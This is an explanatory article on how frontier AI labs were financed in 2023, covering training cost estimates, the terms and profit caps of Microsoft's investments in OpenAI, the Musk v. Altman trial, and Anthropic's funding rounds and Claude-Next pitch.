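# How investors financed frontier AI labs in 2023, and what the money did to release speed and safety spending

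## What large models cost, and how labs paid for them before 2023

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. A frontier lab is a company trying to build the most capable foundation models of its day. In 2023 a few frontier labs raised billions of dollars from venture funds, chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out computing. The best known were OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. People have since argued about whether the money made the labs release models sooner, and whether it increased or reduced their safety spending. Safety spending here means the money, computing and staff that go into making models safe, including testing and delay before release. Those arguments start from how much a large model costs and how few ways a young company has to pay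 for it.

### What a lab buys

To train a model, a cluster of computers processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. This requires chips that do many calculations in parallel. Most labs use graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly from Nvidia, while Google has its own design, the TPU. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) explains that the chips also need data centres to house them, fast networks to connect them, cooling and a great deal of power. A lab can buy all this or rent it by the hour from a cloud provider, the three largest being Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three also design AI chips, which they rent out but do not sell. Money was not always enough, and in spring 2023 some developers reportedly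 waited months for rented servers.

Data is the next expense. Meta trained its 2024 model, Llama 3, on over 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which FTC staff convert to roughly 11 trillion words. Developers scrape or license such text and then clean it. After training the model on it, they pay people, often through contractors, to rank the model's answers, and use the rankings to adjust it further. Pay for researchers and engineers, which includes shares, is a large part of the total cost.

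### How much GPT-3 and GPT-4 cost

Labs seldom publish their costs, so the usual figures are outsiders' estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute Epoch AI and Stanford University, provides the most careful ones. It first estimates chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. The simplest way to convert chip-hours into dollars is to multiply them by the chip's hourly cloud rental price.

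Their preferred method asks instead how much value the hardware lost during the run. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, and the study assumes a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after one year. For a short run the cost per chip is then roughly

value at the start × (hours of training ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and the last two terms multiply to about 0.32. A chip worth $10,000 at the start of a 90-day run adds about $800 to the cost by this formula. Energy comes on top. A further method covers the whole development of a model, with staff and with all the experiments and failed attempts, for which the study assumes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run.

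Epoch AI estimated the cloud-rental figures below for Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*.

| Measure | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Final run at cloud rental prices (Stanford HAI) | $4.3 million | $78 million |
| Hardware's loss of value in the final run, plus energy (Cottier and colleagues) | – | $40 million |
| Hardware's loss of value over the whole development (Cottier and colleagues) | $4 million | $90 million |
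| Purchase price of the training hardware (Cottier and colleagues) | – | $800 million |

The gap between $40 million and $78 million is typical, since estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think those estimates are too high for labs that own their chips or have negotiated private rates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put the cost of GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). Altman did not say what the figure covered, but it fits the whole development better than the final run. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues fully broke down, hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total cost and staff 29 to 49 per cent. If GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million, those hardware shares imply a total of about $140 million to $190 million.

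All of these numbers are uncertain. The study's error range for a GPT-trained model runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, so GPT-4's $40 million could be $12 million or $160 million. The trend is more certain because the rental and loss-of-value methods both show that the cost of a frontier training run grew about 2.4 times a year from 2016, doubling every nine months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch figure of 3.5 times a year since 2020. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that the computing used for the largest models was growing fourfold each year while efficiency improved only 1.3-fold, so the cost roughly tripled.

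### Why the money has to come first

A lab pays for chips and salaries for months before a new model earns anything. Until then, any revenue comes from the previous, much smaller model, and OpenAI had no commercial revenue before 2020. At rental prices, GPT-4's final training run cost 18 times as much as GPT-3's, less than three years later, and few businesses grow their sales that fast. So even a lab whose current model covers its own costs must raise outside money for the next one before anyone knows how good it will be.

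The $800 million in the table matters as much as the $40 million because somebody has to own the whole cluster before a training run begins, even though the run uses up only a small part of the hardware's value. A lab can raise that capital itself or rent from one of the very few companies that already have it.

### Shares, notes and credits

In a priced round, a lab and its investors agree on a price per share, and the lab issues new shares at that price. For example, a lab's founders hold all of its 8 million shares, and a fund pays $20 million for 2 million new shares at $10 each. The lab now has 10 million shares, which at $10 each give it a post-money valuation of $100 million, a figure that includes the new $20 million. This valuation applies the price of the new shares to all the shares, and is not the amount investors have paid. The founders' holding has fallen from 100 per cent to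 80 per cent, a reduction called dilution. A lab that must raise money before every model dilutes its owners each time, though by less if the share price has risen since the last round.

Next the lab borrows $8 million on a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares later, on terms set in advance. The lender gets a 20 per cent discount at the next priced round. If shares in that round sell at $20, the note converts at $16 and the lender receives 500,000 shares, worth $10 million, ignoring interest. A note is useful when nobody knows what the lab is worth, because the two sides can put off agreeing on a value.

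If the first investor is a cloud company, it might pay for its 2 million shares with $5 million in cash and $15 million in cloud credits, which the lab can spend only on that company's machines. The lab still gives up 20 per cent, but it cannot use the credits to pay salaries or buy computing from a cheaper provider. The credits cost the investor only what it spends to supply the computing, which is normally less than the list price. Cash has much the same effect when it comes with a cloud commitment, a contractual promise to spend a set sum on the provider's computing. The money then returns to the investor as payment for its services, an arrangement FTC staff call circular spending.

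### Two kinds of investor

A venture fund pools money from institutions and wealthy people and buys stakes in young companies. Its managers hope to sell those stakes at a profit, usually within about ten years. A strategic investor invests partly to benefit its own business, and may accept a modest return on the shares if the rest of the business gains.

Microsoft's internal papers show why it invested in OpenAI. They became public as exhibits in a lawsuit against both companies by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of them. In July 2019, as Microsoft prepared its first investment, its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that if the lab succeeded the real money would come from sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had a different motive. He had written a month earlier that he was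 "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, later testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and therefore wanted access to the lab's intellectual property, GeekWire reported from the trial. A venture fund has little reason to ask for exclusivity or for the model itself, because it doesn't sell cloud services or compete in search or software.

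### OpenAI, from donations to capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab without products. OpenAI (2024) reports that it received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and $50 million or more each from Microsoft and Google. A Microsoft slide deck among the court exhibits describes a more generous Amazon deal, $50 million of computing for $10 million. OpenAI presumably used little of that computing, since it moved to Azure late in 2016.

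Donated computing soon stopped being enough. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 GPU servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2, and a Microsoft cloud executive told Nadella that the cost made it "a non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google. By that year the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

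OpenAI introduced the new arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 and called its design "capped-profit" (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came before their returns, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the two might conflict. OpenAI later said it had thought at the time that it would need on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, its term for a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

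OpenAI negotiated profit caps investor by investor and expected lower ones in later rounds, although readers have often taken the 100-fold cap to cover everyone. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round. Altman apparently said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, though the source is a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Hood thought Microsoft's cap was larger than most public companies and wrote, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Hood had a point, since a cap has no effect until profits reach it, and no investor's profits had done so by the time OpenAI's later restructuring abolished the caps.

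### Microsoft's first $3 billion

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. According to the exhibits, it also had an option to invest a second billion. In return Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology. A Microsoft spokesman told TechTarget that none of the billion would be Azure credits, but OpenAI still had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft. Microsoft also supplied about 85 per cent of the partnership's capital. Major decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the capital, so Microsoft could in effect veto changes to OpenAI's structure.

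OpenAI (2019) explained the deal by saying that the "most obvious way to cover costs is to build a product", but that doing so would change its focus, so it would license technology to Microsoft instead. But by 2020, according to OpenAI, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more money, and it built its first product.

Within six months of the first investment, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, GeekWire reported. In March 2021 they closed a second investment, of up to $2 billion, which neither disclosed until January 2023. Anyone comparing labs by their public announcements in 2021 or 2022 would therefore have missed up to two thirds of Microsoft's commitment.

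### Anthropic, FTX and the market of 2022

A group that included the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, an AI safety research company, at the beginning of 2021. It raised $124 million that year in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk. In April 2022 Anthropic, which then had around 40 staff, announced that it had raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round, and several of his colleagues also invested. These backers fit neither of the usual types of investor well, since many of them gave to causes connected with AI risk and none sold cloud computing. Anthropic said it needed so much money because some safety problems appear only in large models, so a lab must build large models to study them. On that view, safety research needs the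 same expensive inputs as the rest of a lab's work.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its stake in Anthropic passed to the bankruptcy estate, which later sold it. Anthropic lost its largest backer just as money was becoming scarce. The US Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 4 per cent by December. Higher rates most reduce the value of companies whose profits are far in the future, because $100 due in ten years is worth $82 today at 2 per cent interest and $61 at 5 per cent. Private investment in AI fell worldwide in both 2022 and 2023, according to the Stanford figures in Silicon Republic's *The cost of training AI is surging, report warns*, though investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose steeply in 2023.

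OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" of existing technology, and it had 100 million users within two months. Every reply used chip time on Microsoft's machines. The two companies had been negotiating a third, much larger investment since that summer.

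## January 2023: Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI

These negotiations ended on 23 January 2023, when OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" without giving an exact figure. OpenAI said it would remain a capped-profit company under its nonprofit. Microsoft called the deal the "third phase" of the partnership, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023). *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI as Microsoft officially throws down* (Bass, 2023) cited an unnamed person who put the sum at $10 billion over several years. Reporters at Fortune magazine had also read documents about the deal. Such leaks were the best evidence of its terms until spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft came to trial as *Musk v. Altman*. Lawyers there questioned Nadella in open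 court about a memo to Microsoft's board.

The new money brought Microsoft's total to $13 billion, including the $3 billion from 2019 and 2021. Microsoft calls this its "total funding commitments" in its accounts, a phrase that FTC staff quote. The phrase is more exact than "investment" because Microsoft did not hand over the money all at once.

### OpenAI's finances at the time

OpenAI was small and losing money. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) lists its projected costs for 2022 as $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for everything else. These costs add up to $544.5 million, which Kahn mislabels as a net loss. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2023) had put the loss at just over $508 million, which implies revenue of about $36 million. OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024.

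Computing and data made up three quarters of OpenAI's costs in 2022. At that year's rate, $10 billion would have paid for 24 years of computing and data, so both companies must have expected these costs to grow far larger as OpenAI built later models and served ChatGPT's users.

Before investing, Microsoft apparently wanted OpenAI to bring in more revenue. In notes from 2022, Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote that staff cited a $100 million revenue target more than any other goal. GeekWire found in the court exhibits that Altman had told employees Nadella and Scott needed to see the target met before they could justify investing up to $10 billion more. If the target was for the calendar year, OpenAI reached about a third of it. Microsoft invested anyway, two months after ChatGPT came out.

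### Who was to be paid first

The "49 per cent stake" in OpenAI that press reports often gave Microsoft was a share of future profits up to a fixed limit, not ordinary voting shares, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. The documents that Fortune's reporters read set out an order of payment. OpenAI's earliest investors would first get back what they had put in. Microsoft would then take 75 per cent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and 49 per cent after that until it reached $92 billion. Other investors and employees would take another 49 per cent, up to about $150 billion. *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) summarises a report by the news site Semafor that the remaining 2 per cent would go to the nonprofit. Once a group reached its limit, its share would also pass to the nonprofit.

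Bass instead reported that Microsoft would get "nearly half" of OpenAI's returns until it had its money back, up to a set cap. The 75 per cent account has better support because it comes from documents, while Bass relied on one person's description, and Semafor had published the same percentages. The $92 billion in those documents also appeared in the Microsoft memo at the 2026 trial. Bass's source was probably describing the second stage, since a cap well above the original investment makes sense only there. Some doubt remains because the documents predate the deal's closing, and the trial coverage confirmed the $92 billion but not the percentages.

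Suppose OpenAI made a steady profit of $10 billion a year and paid all of it out, with the earliest investors already repaid.

| Stage | Microsoft's share | Paid to Microsoft in this stage | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until Microsoft recovers its investment | 75% ($7.5 billion a year) | $13 billion | 1.7 years |
| From there to the $92 billion limit | 49% ($4.9 billion a year) | $79 billion | 16.1 years |
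| After the limit | None | None | – |

Microsoft would reach its limit after almost 18 years. With 49 per cent from the start, as in Bass's version, it would need 2.7 years to recover the $13 billion and almost 19 years to reach $92 billion. The two versions therefore differ little over the life of the deal. They differ in the first years, when the 75 per cent share makes everybody else wait for Microsoft. (Kahn writes of a "profit" of $92 billion, which could mean $92 billion on top of the original $13 billion. That would add another 2.7 years.)

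### The $92 billion limit and its 20 per cent growth

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the memo presented at the trial to the company's board in January 2023. GeekWire reported that Smith projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion investment. A footnote added an increase of 20 per cent a year from 2025.

The $92 billion worked as a ceiling on Microsoft's return, though the contract's term for it was "target redemption amount", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Fortune had already described it in January 2023 as the most that Microsoft could make. The figure is seven times the investment, which also fits Altman's apparent remark in 2021 that the profit cap was down to single digits. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treats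 the $92 billion as a goal, and Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* wrongly treats it as the value the investment had grown to after four years.

So the 20 per cent applied to the ceiling. It was neither a forecast of OpenAI's growth nor a yearly payment that OpenAI owed. Four increases would have given

$92 billion × 1.2⁴ = $92 billion × 2.0736 ≈ $191 billion.

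Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, correctly told the court that the ceiling would more than double in less than four years. At 20 per cent a year, it doubles in 3.8 years. Luciano-Adams also mentions an adjustment for inflation. Two publications had already reported the yearly increase in 2023, as the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* noted, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it.

Microsoft might never reach a ceiling that rises this fast. In the example above, it receives at most $7.5 billion a year, while the first increase alone raises the ceiling by $18.4 billion. Microsoft would fall further behind the ceiling each year and keep collecting 49 per cent indefinitely. OpenAI would have needed a yearly profit of about $37.5 billion for Microsoft's 49 per cent just to match the first increase. The published accounts do not make clear whether the 20 per cent applied to the whole amount or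 only to what Microsoft had not yet received, but at a profit of $10 billion the result is the same. The table's figure of 16 years applies only if the ceiling stays fixed. Kahn wrote in 2023 that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft", but under the terms in the footnote, OpenAI would never have got it back without enormous profits.

This mattered most to the nonprofit, which was to receive whatever remained after OpenAI had paid everyone else. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated from the 2023 agreement that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay all holders up to their limits, before any increases. The nonprofit's limit was $6.08 billion, or 2.2 per cent of that total, and Microsoft's was 15 times as large. The nonprofit had a higher multiple than Microsoft, at 100 times its contribution, but the agreement valued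 that contribution, its intellectual property, at only $60.8 million.

John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for the defence, disputed that the deal was unfair to the nonprofit and called parts of Schizer's testimony flatly wrong, Local News Matters reported. Comparing $6 billion with $92 billion leaves out the nonprofit's claim on everything beyond the caps, which could have been worth far more than either sum. But Schizer also argued that the yearly increases would come out of that remainder, which is arithmetically correct. The question lost its practical importance in 2025, when OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps.

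### Computing, licences and engineers

Two people told Bass that much of the deal's value would come as Azure computing. Mathews and Kahn could not determine how much of the $10 billion was cash. The split mattered to Microsoft because providing computing cost it less than paying the same amount in cash. FTC staff suggest that cloud companies may use circular spending to reduce their potential losses on such investments.

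Azure also remained the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's work, including its research, its products and the API that lets other companies' software use its models. Whenever ChatGPT gained users, OpenAI had to rent more servers from Microsoft and could not go to Amazon for a better price. OpenAI spent up to $23 billion on Azure servers between 2023 and 2025, according to reports summarised in Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI*. That was most of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that Microsoft drew from the partnership in those years.

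These sums are revenue, not profit. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter of Microsoft's corporate development team testified that the company's OpenAI-related spending would exceed $100 billion by June 2026, including data centres, hosting and the $13 billion. Wetter counted only $9.5 billion of direct revenue up to March 2025. The larger revenue figure covers a longer period, which explains part of the difference, and also includes sales of Microsoft's own AI products.

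Microsoft held an exclusive licence to make and sell products with OpenAI's technology. The licence kept out third companies, but OpenAI retained the right to sell the technology itself, as Nadella explained in testimony that Piedmont Exedra covered. Reports conflict on when the licence was extended to artificial general intelligence. Luciano-Adams reports that the 2023 agreement added it. Piedmont Exedra dates the change to the 2025 restructuring, as does GeekWire, based on the exhibits. By GeekWire's account, OpenAI's board could until then have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built such a system. The later date is more likely, because the two companies were still negotiating over that clause in 2025.

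Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, which had a staff of around 300, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. FTC staff point out that engineers in such positions can bring knowledge of the technology back to their employer. This was probably worth more than the expense to Microsoft, which was worried about depending on an outside lab.

Finally, Microsoft had a say in "major decisions". It had held an effective veto since 2019, which grew stronger as it invested more, and at one point it had supplied 98 per cent of the capital in the for-profit company. Wetter said Microsoft had never refused a request for approval, but that is weak evidence that the veto had no effect, since OpenAI had little reason to propose anything it expected Microsoft to reject.

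### Why Microsoft agreed

Nadella was worried about depending on OpenAI well before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft eventually became the more powerful company.

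Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door". GeekWire reported that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce chips. An investor in that position needs more than a share of profits, because if the partnership fails, the investor has neither its partner's models nor its own. This explains why Microsoft insisted on the licence and the embedded engineers. Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest.

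Cloud sales were the second motive. Besides the revenue that Hood had predicted in 2019, Microsoft wanted a customer from whose demands it could learn what kind of data centres to build. Scott called this a "frontier AI workload" in a 2019 memo and noted that Google already had one. Eric Boyd, who ran Microsoft's AI platform, told Kahn that the work for OpenAI had improved Azure for all its customers. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at Morningstar, thought the partnership was good marketing for Azure even if it did not immediately raise revenue.

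Microsoft stood to gain more by taking search business from Google. Google had more than 90 per cent of the search market and Microsoft's Bing about 3 per cent. Google earned $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022, or about $160 billion a year, so each percentage point of the market was worth roughly $1.8 billion a year if revenue follows share. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing within weeks of the deal. Still, the evidence for the search motive is weaker than for the other two because it comes mainly from journalists writing in January 2023, whereas Microsoft's executives wrote privately about dependence and the cloud before they had a lawsuit to consider.

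Microsoft could also easily afford the deal. The whole $13 billion was about 15 per cent of its pretax profit over the previous twelve months. It announced the investment less than a week after saying it would lay off 10,000 workers but keep investing in priority areas.

### Venture funds buy shares from employees

Venture funds also bought into OpenAI in early 2023, through a tender offer, in which investors buy existing shares from employees and earlier holders. The company itself raises no money this way. The sale reportedly valued OpenAI at $27 billion to $29 billion. Mathews and Kahn had confirmed the upper figure in January, before the terms were settled, and Kahn wrote that investors wanted far more shares than were on sale. In a similar sale in 2022, funds including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly bought shares at a valuation of about $20 billion.

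The funds were buying at a valuation of $29 billion, more than 800 times OpenAI's 2022 revenue and 145 times its revenue forecast for 2023. They got no licence, cloud sales or engineers inside the company, and Microsoft would be paid before them. Their return depended mostly on reselling the shares at a higher price. Fortune pointed out that an active market in the shares could pay them sooner than OpenAI's profits would. David Beisel of NextView Ventures, which was not part of the deal, said funds wanted to be early in a "broader platform shift", meaning a change in the technology other companies build on, like the arrival of the web browser or the smartphone.

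### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, sued in 2024. He dropped his fraud claims before trial, according to AI Law Wiki, and two claims went to the jury. One was breach of charitable trust, that Musk had donated for a charitable purpose which OpenAI's leaders then abandoned. The other was unjust enrichment, that Altman and others had profited unfairly as a result. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that he sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, not himself.

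Musk testified that Microsoft's $10 billion investment convinced him that OpenAI was abandoning its original purpose. From then on, according to Quartz, he feared that its leaders wanted to "steal the charity". Swift (2026) reported that he described three phases of growing doubt between 2017 and late 2022. Musk did not object to a for-profit subsidiary if it served the nonprofit. A $10 billion investment, with returns of up to $92 billion, could plausibly change that relationship in a way that the earlier $1 billion had not.

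The date also mattered legally, because a plaintiff has only a limited time to sue after learning of a wrong. A tipping point in late 2022 or 2023 would have helped Musk's case, and one in 2019 or 2020 would have hurt it. The defendants said he had waited too long and was really suing to help xAI, the competing lab he founded in 2023. Nadella testified that Musk had never contacted him to object, whether in 2019, in 2020 when Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, or in 2023, although each had the other's phone number. But Musk had tweeted in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which is hard to reconcile with his discovering the wrong two years later.

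Nadella said the investments had been commercial from the start and that he owed Microsoft's shareholders the best deal he could get. When Molo remarked that a $92 billion return was "not bad", Nadella replied that Molo should also write down "zero" or "negative". He argued that Microsoft had risked its money and scarce computing on a startup, and that the nonprofit gained when the whole enterprise grew. Under cross-examination, he conceded that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 and of no grants it had made.

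Microsoft took a real risk, since OpenAI was losing money and Microsoft's own teams gave up chips. It limited its exposure by providing part of the investment as computing and by securing a high-priority claim on profits. Nadella also said that Microsoft had stepped in when "no one else was willing", which describes 2019 much better than 2023. By January 2023, venture funds were competing for OpenAI's shares, though none was offering $10 billion or a supercomputer.

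On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Because she dismissed them as too late, the court did not decide whether the 2023 terms had wronged the nonprofit.

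## February to May 2023: Anthropic's argument that the leaders would be out of reach

When Microsoft announced its third investment in OpenAI, Anthropic had raised $704 million in two years. Coinspeaker, a trade news site, attributes $530 million of that to FTX's Bankman-Fried and his associates, which is 91 per cent of the 2022 round and three quarters of the total. Anthropic kept the money when FTX collapsed, but it could expect no more from them. It now had to persuade companies and funds that wanted a return, and by spring it was telling them that no one would be able to catch the labs with the best models of 2025 and 2026.

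### Google buys a stake

Google's investment came first, agreed in late 2022 but made public only in February 2023, according to ETCentric's *Google’s Investment in Anthropic Heats Up the AI Arms Race* (2023). Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, cites the Financial Times for the terms, $300 million for roughly 10 per cent of the company, and the New York Times for a valuation of about $5 billion. These figures are inconsistent, because paying $300 million for a tenth of the company implies a valuation of $3 billion, while at $5 billion it would buy only 6 per cent. Perhaps Google had settled its price months before, when Anthropic was worth less.

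Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023) reported in October that Google had put in $550 million earlier in the year, up from the earlier figure of $300 million. The extra $250 million may include whatever Google paid in Anthropic's next round, in May. *Anthropic Raises $450M to Accelerate Generative AI Assistant Development* (2023) gives a total of about $1.45 billion raised by then, which equals the two earlier rounds plus Google's $300 million and the $450 million from May. A separate $250 million from Google would have brought the total to $1.7 billion. But the reporter could have just added up the published figures.

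Like Microsoft, Google was selling computing to the lab it invested in. SiliconANGLE's *Google invests $300M in generative AI startup Anthropic as competition looms* (2023) reported that Anthropic had made Google Cloud its "preferred provider" and that Google planned to build clusters of TPUs and GPUs on which Anthropic would train and run its models. Some of the investment would therefore return to Google as cloud fees. But Anthropic had given away much less than OpenAI, because Google's preferred status was not exclusive, and in September Anthropic was free to name Amazon its primary cloud provider.

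### The Series C

Anthropic raised $450 million in May in its third venture round, the Series C. It announced that Spark Capital, a venture fund, led the round and that Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures, Zoom Ventures and others took part, but it did not disclose the valuation. BusinessWorld cites two press reports, one valuing the company at more than $4.1 billion and the other at almost $5 billion. If these figures include the $450 million, the round's investors received between 9 and 11 per cent of the company.

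Spark could profit only from its shares. Salesforce and Zoom, which sell business software, had another reason to invest, because they could build Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into their own products, as Zoom had recently agreed to do. Like Google, they were strategic investors, but they wanted to buy from the lab rather than sell to it.

Anthropic said it would use the money to grow its product offerings, support businesses that deploy Claude responsibly, and further safety research, but did not say how it would divide the money between them. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, the venture fund that led the $450 million round, joined Anthropic's board. Microsoft did not get a board seat at OpenAI for its $13 billion investment.

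### Claude-Next

Anthropic's earlier pitch deck, the slides it used to present itself to investors, was more ambitious than its May announcement, which did not mention pulling ahead of other labs. The technology news site TechCrunch obtained the deck and reported on it in early April, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarises that report. Anthropic was then trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and had half of that sum from a "confidential investor". It aimed to raise $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries.

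Anthropic's pitch centred on a planned model called Claude-Next. It was to be ten times more capable than the AI of the day and cost $1 billion over 18 months, more than Anthropic had raised in its first two years. Anthropic described it as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" and connected it with constitutional AI, its own training method. In this method, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, then learns from an AI's judgements of which answers are better. Businesses could use the result for assistants that answer emails and do research. Anthropic told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

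"Ten times more capable" has no agreed meaning, since no scale of capability has a natural unit. The deck's other measure was more exact. Anthropic expected training to take on the order of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications, on "tens of thousands of GPUs". AIwire compares this with Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which could do 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed training would take

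10²⁵ ÷ (1.1 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 9.1 million seconds, or about 105 days.

TechCrunch called 10²⁵ several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models had needed. Readers on the forum LessWrong soon pointed out that this could not be right. Google's Minerva, from June 2022, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so Claude-Next would take only about three times as many. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three weeks before the article, was 2.2 × 10²⁵, with a likely range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵. By that estimate, the model Anthropic wanted money to train by late 2024 needed less computing than one already on sale. Anthropic may have written the deck before GPT-4 came out. One reader thought the plan looked like it would only keep pace.

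Anthropic's billion-dollar budget is probably a better guide to its ambitions than the figure of 10²⁵ operations. If GPT-4's final run cost $78 million at rental prices, as Stanford's survey estimated, then 10²⁵ operations cost about $35 million, and Anthropic wanted nearly 30 times that. Staff, failed experiments and computing for customers would account for part of the difference, but hardly all of it. Either Anthropic planned several large models or it expected to go well past 10²⁵ operations.

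### The argument for a lasting lead

The sentence that drew most attention was a prediction. Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025/26 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The published extracts do not explain why. The reasoning most likely ran as follows:

1. The lab with the best model wins the most customers, and so gets the most revenue and the most data on how people use it.
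2. The revenue and data allow it to train a larger model than its competitors can afford.
3. The larger model is better.
4. The better model also does part of the work of building its successor, so the leader improves faster for each dollar it spends.

Each cycle then widens the lead, until a latecomer would need more money than anyone will give to a company that is already behind.

The best-supported claim in Anthropic's argument in 2023 was that larger models are better. Several of Anthropic's founders had established the "scaling laws" while at OpenAI, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) presents these laws as showing that more computing and data could make AI systems smarter "in a predictable way". GPT-3 and GPT-4 had borne this out. But the laws describe how well a model predicts text, and the returns diminish. In the founders' 2020 measurements, ten times the computing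 reduced the prediction error by about 11 per cent. The laws did not show whether customers would pay ten times as much for that improvement.

Revenue was the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI had the best-known product in the industry, yet its 2022 revenue had covered less than a tenth of its costs. No frontier lab was paying for its next model out of sales. Good models did attract investors, as OpenAI had just shown with Microsoft, so the argument was well supported if fundraising took the place of revenue. But a lead funded by investors is less secure than one funded by sales, because investors can change their minds or back a challenger.

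The evidence that data would keep the leaders ahead was also thin. Labs could learn from their users' conversations, but nobody had shown publicly that this gave a lasting advantage, and most of the training text came from the open web. Anthropic's own method weakens the argument further. *Core views* credited constitutional AI with "reducing our dependence on human feedback", and having fewer users is less of a disadvantage for a lab that needs less of that feedback.

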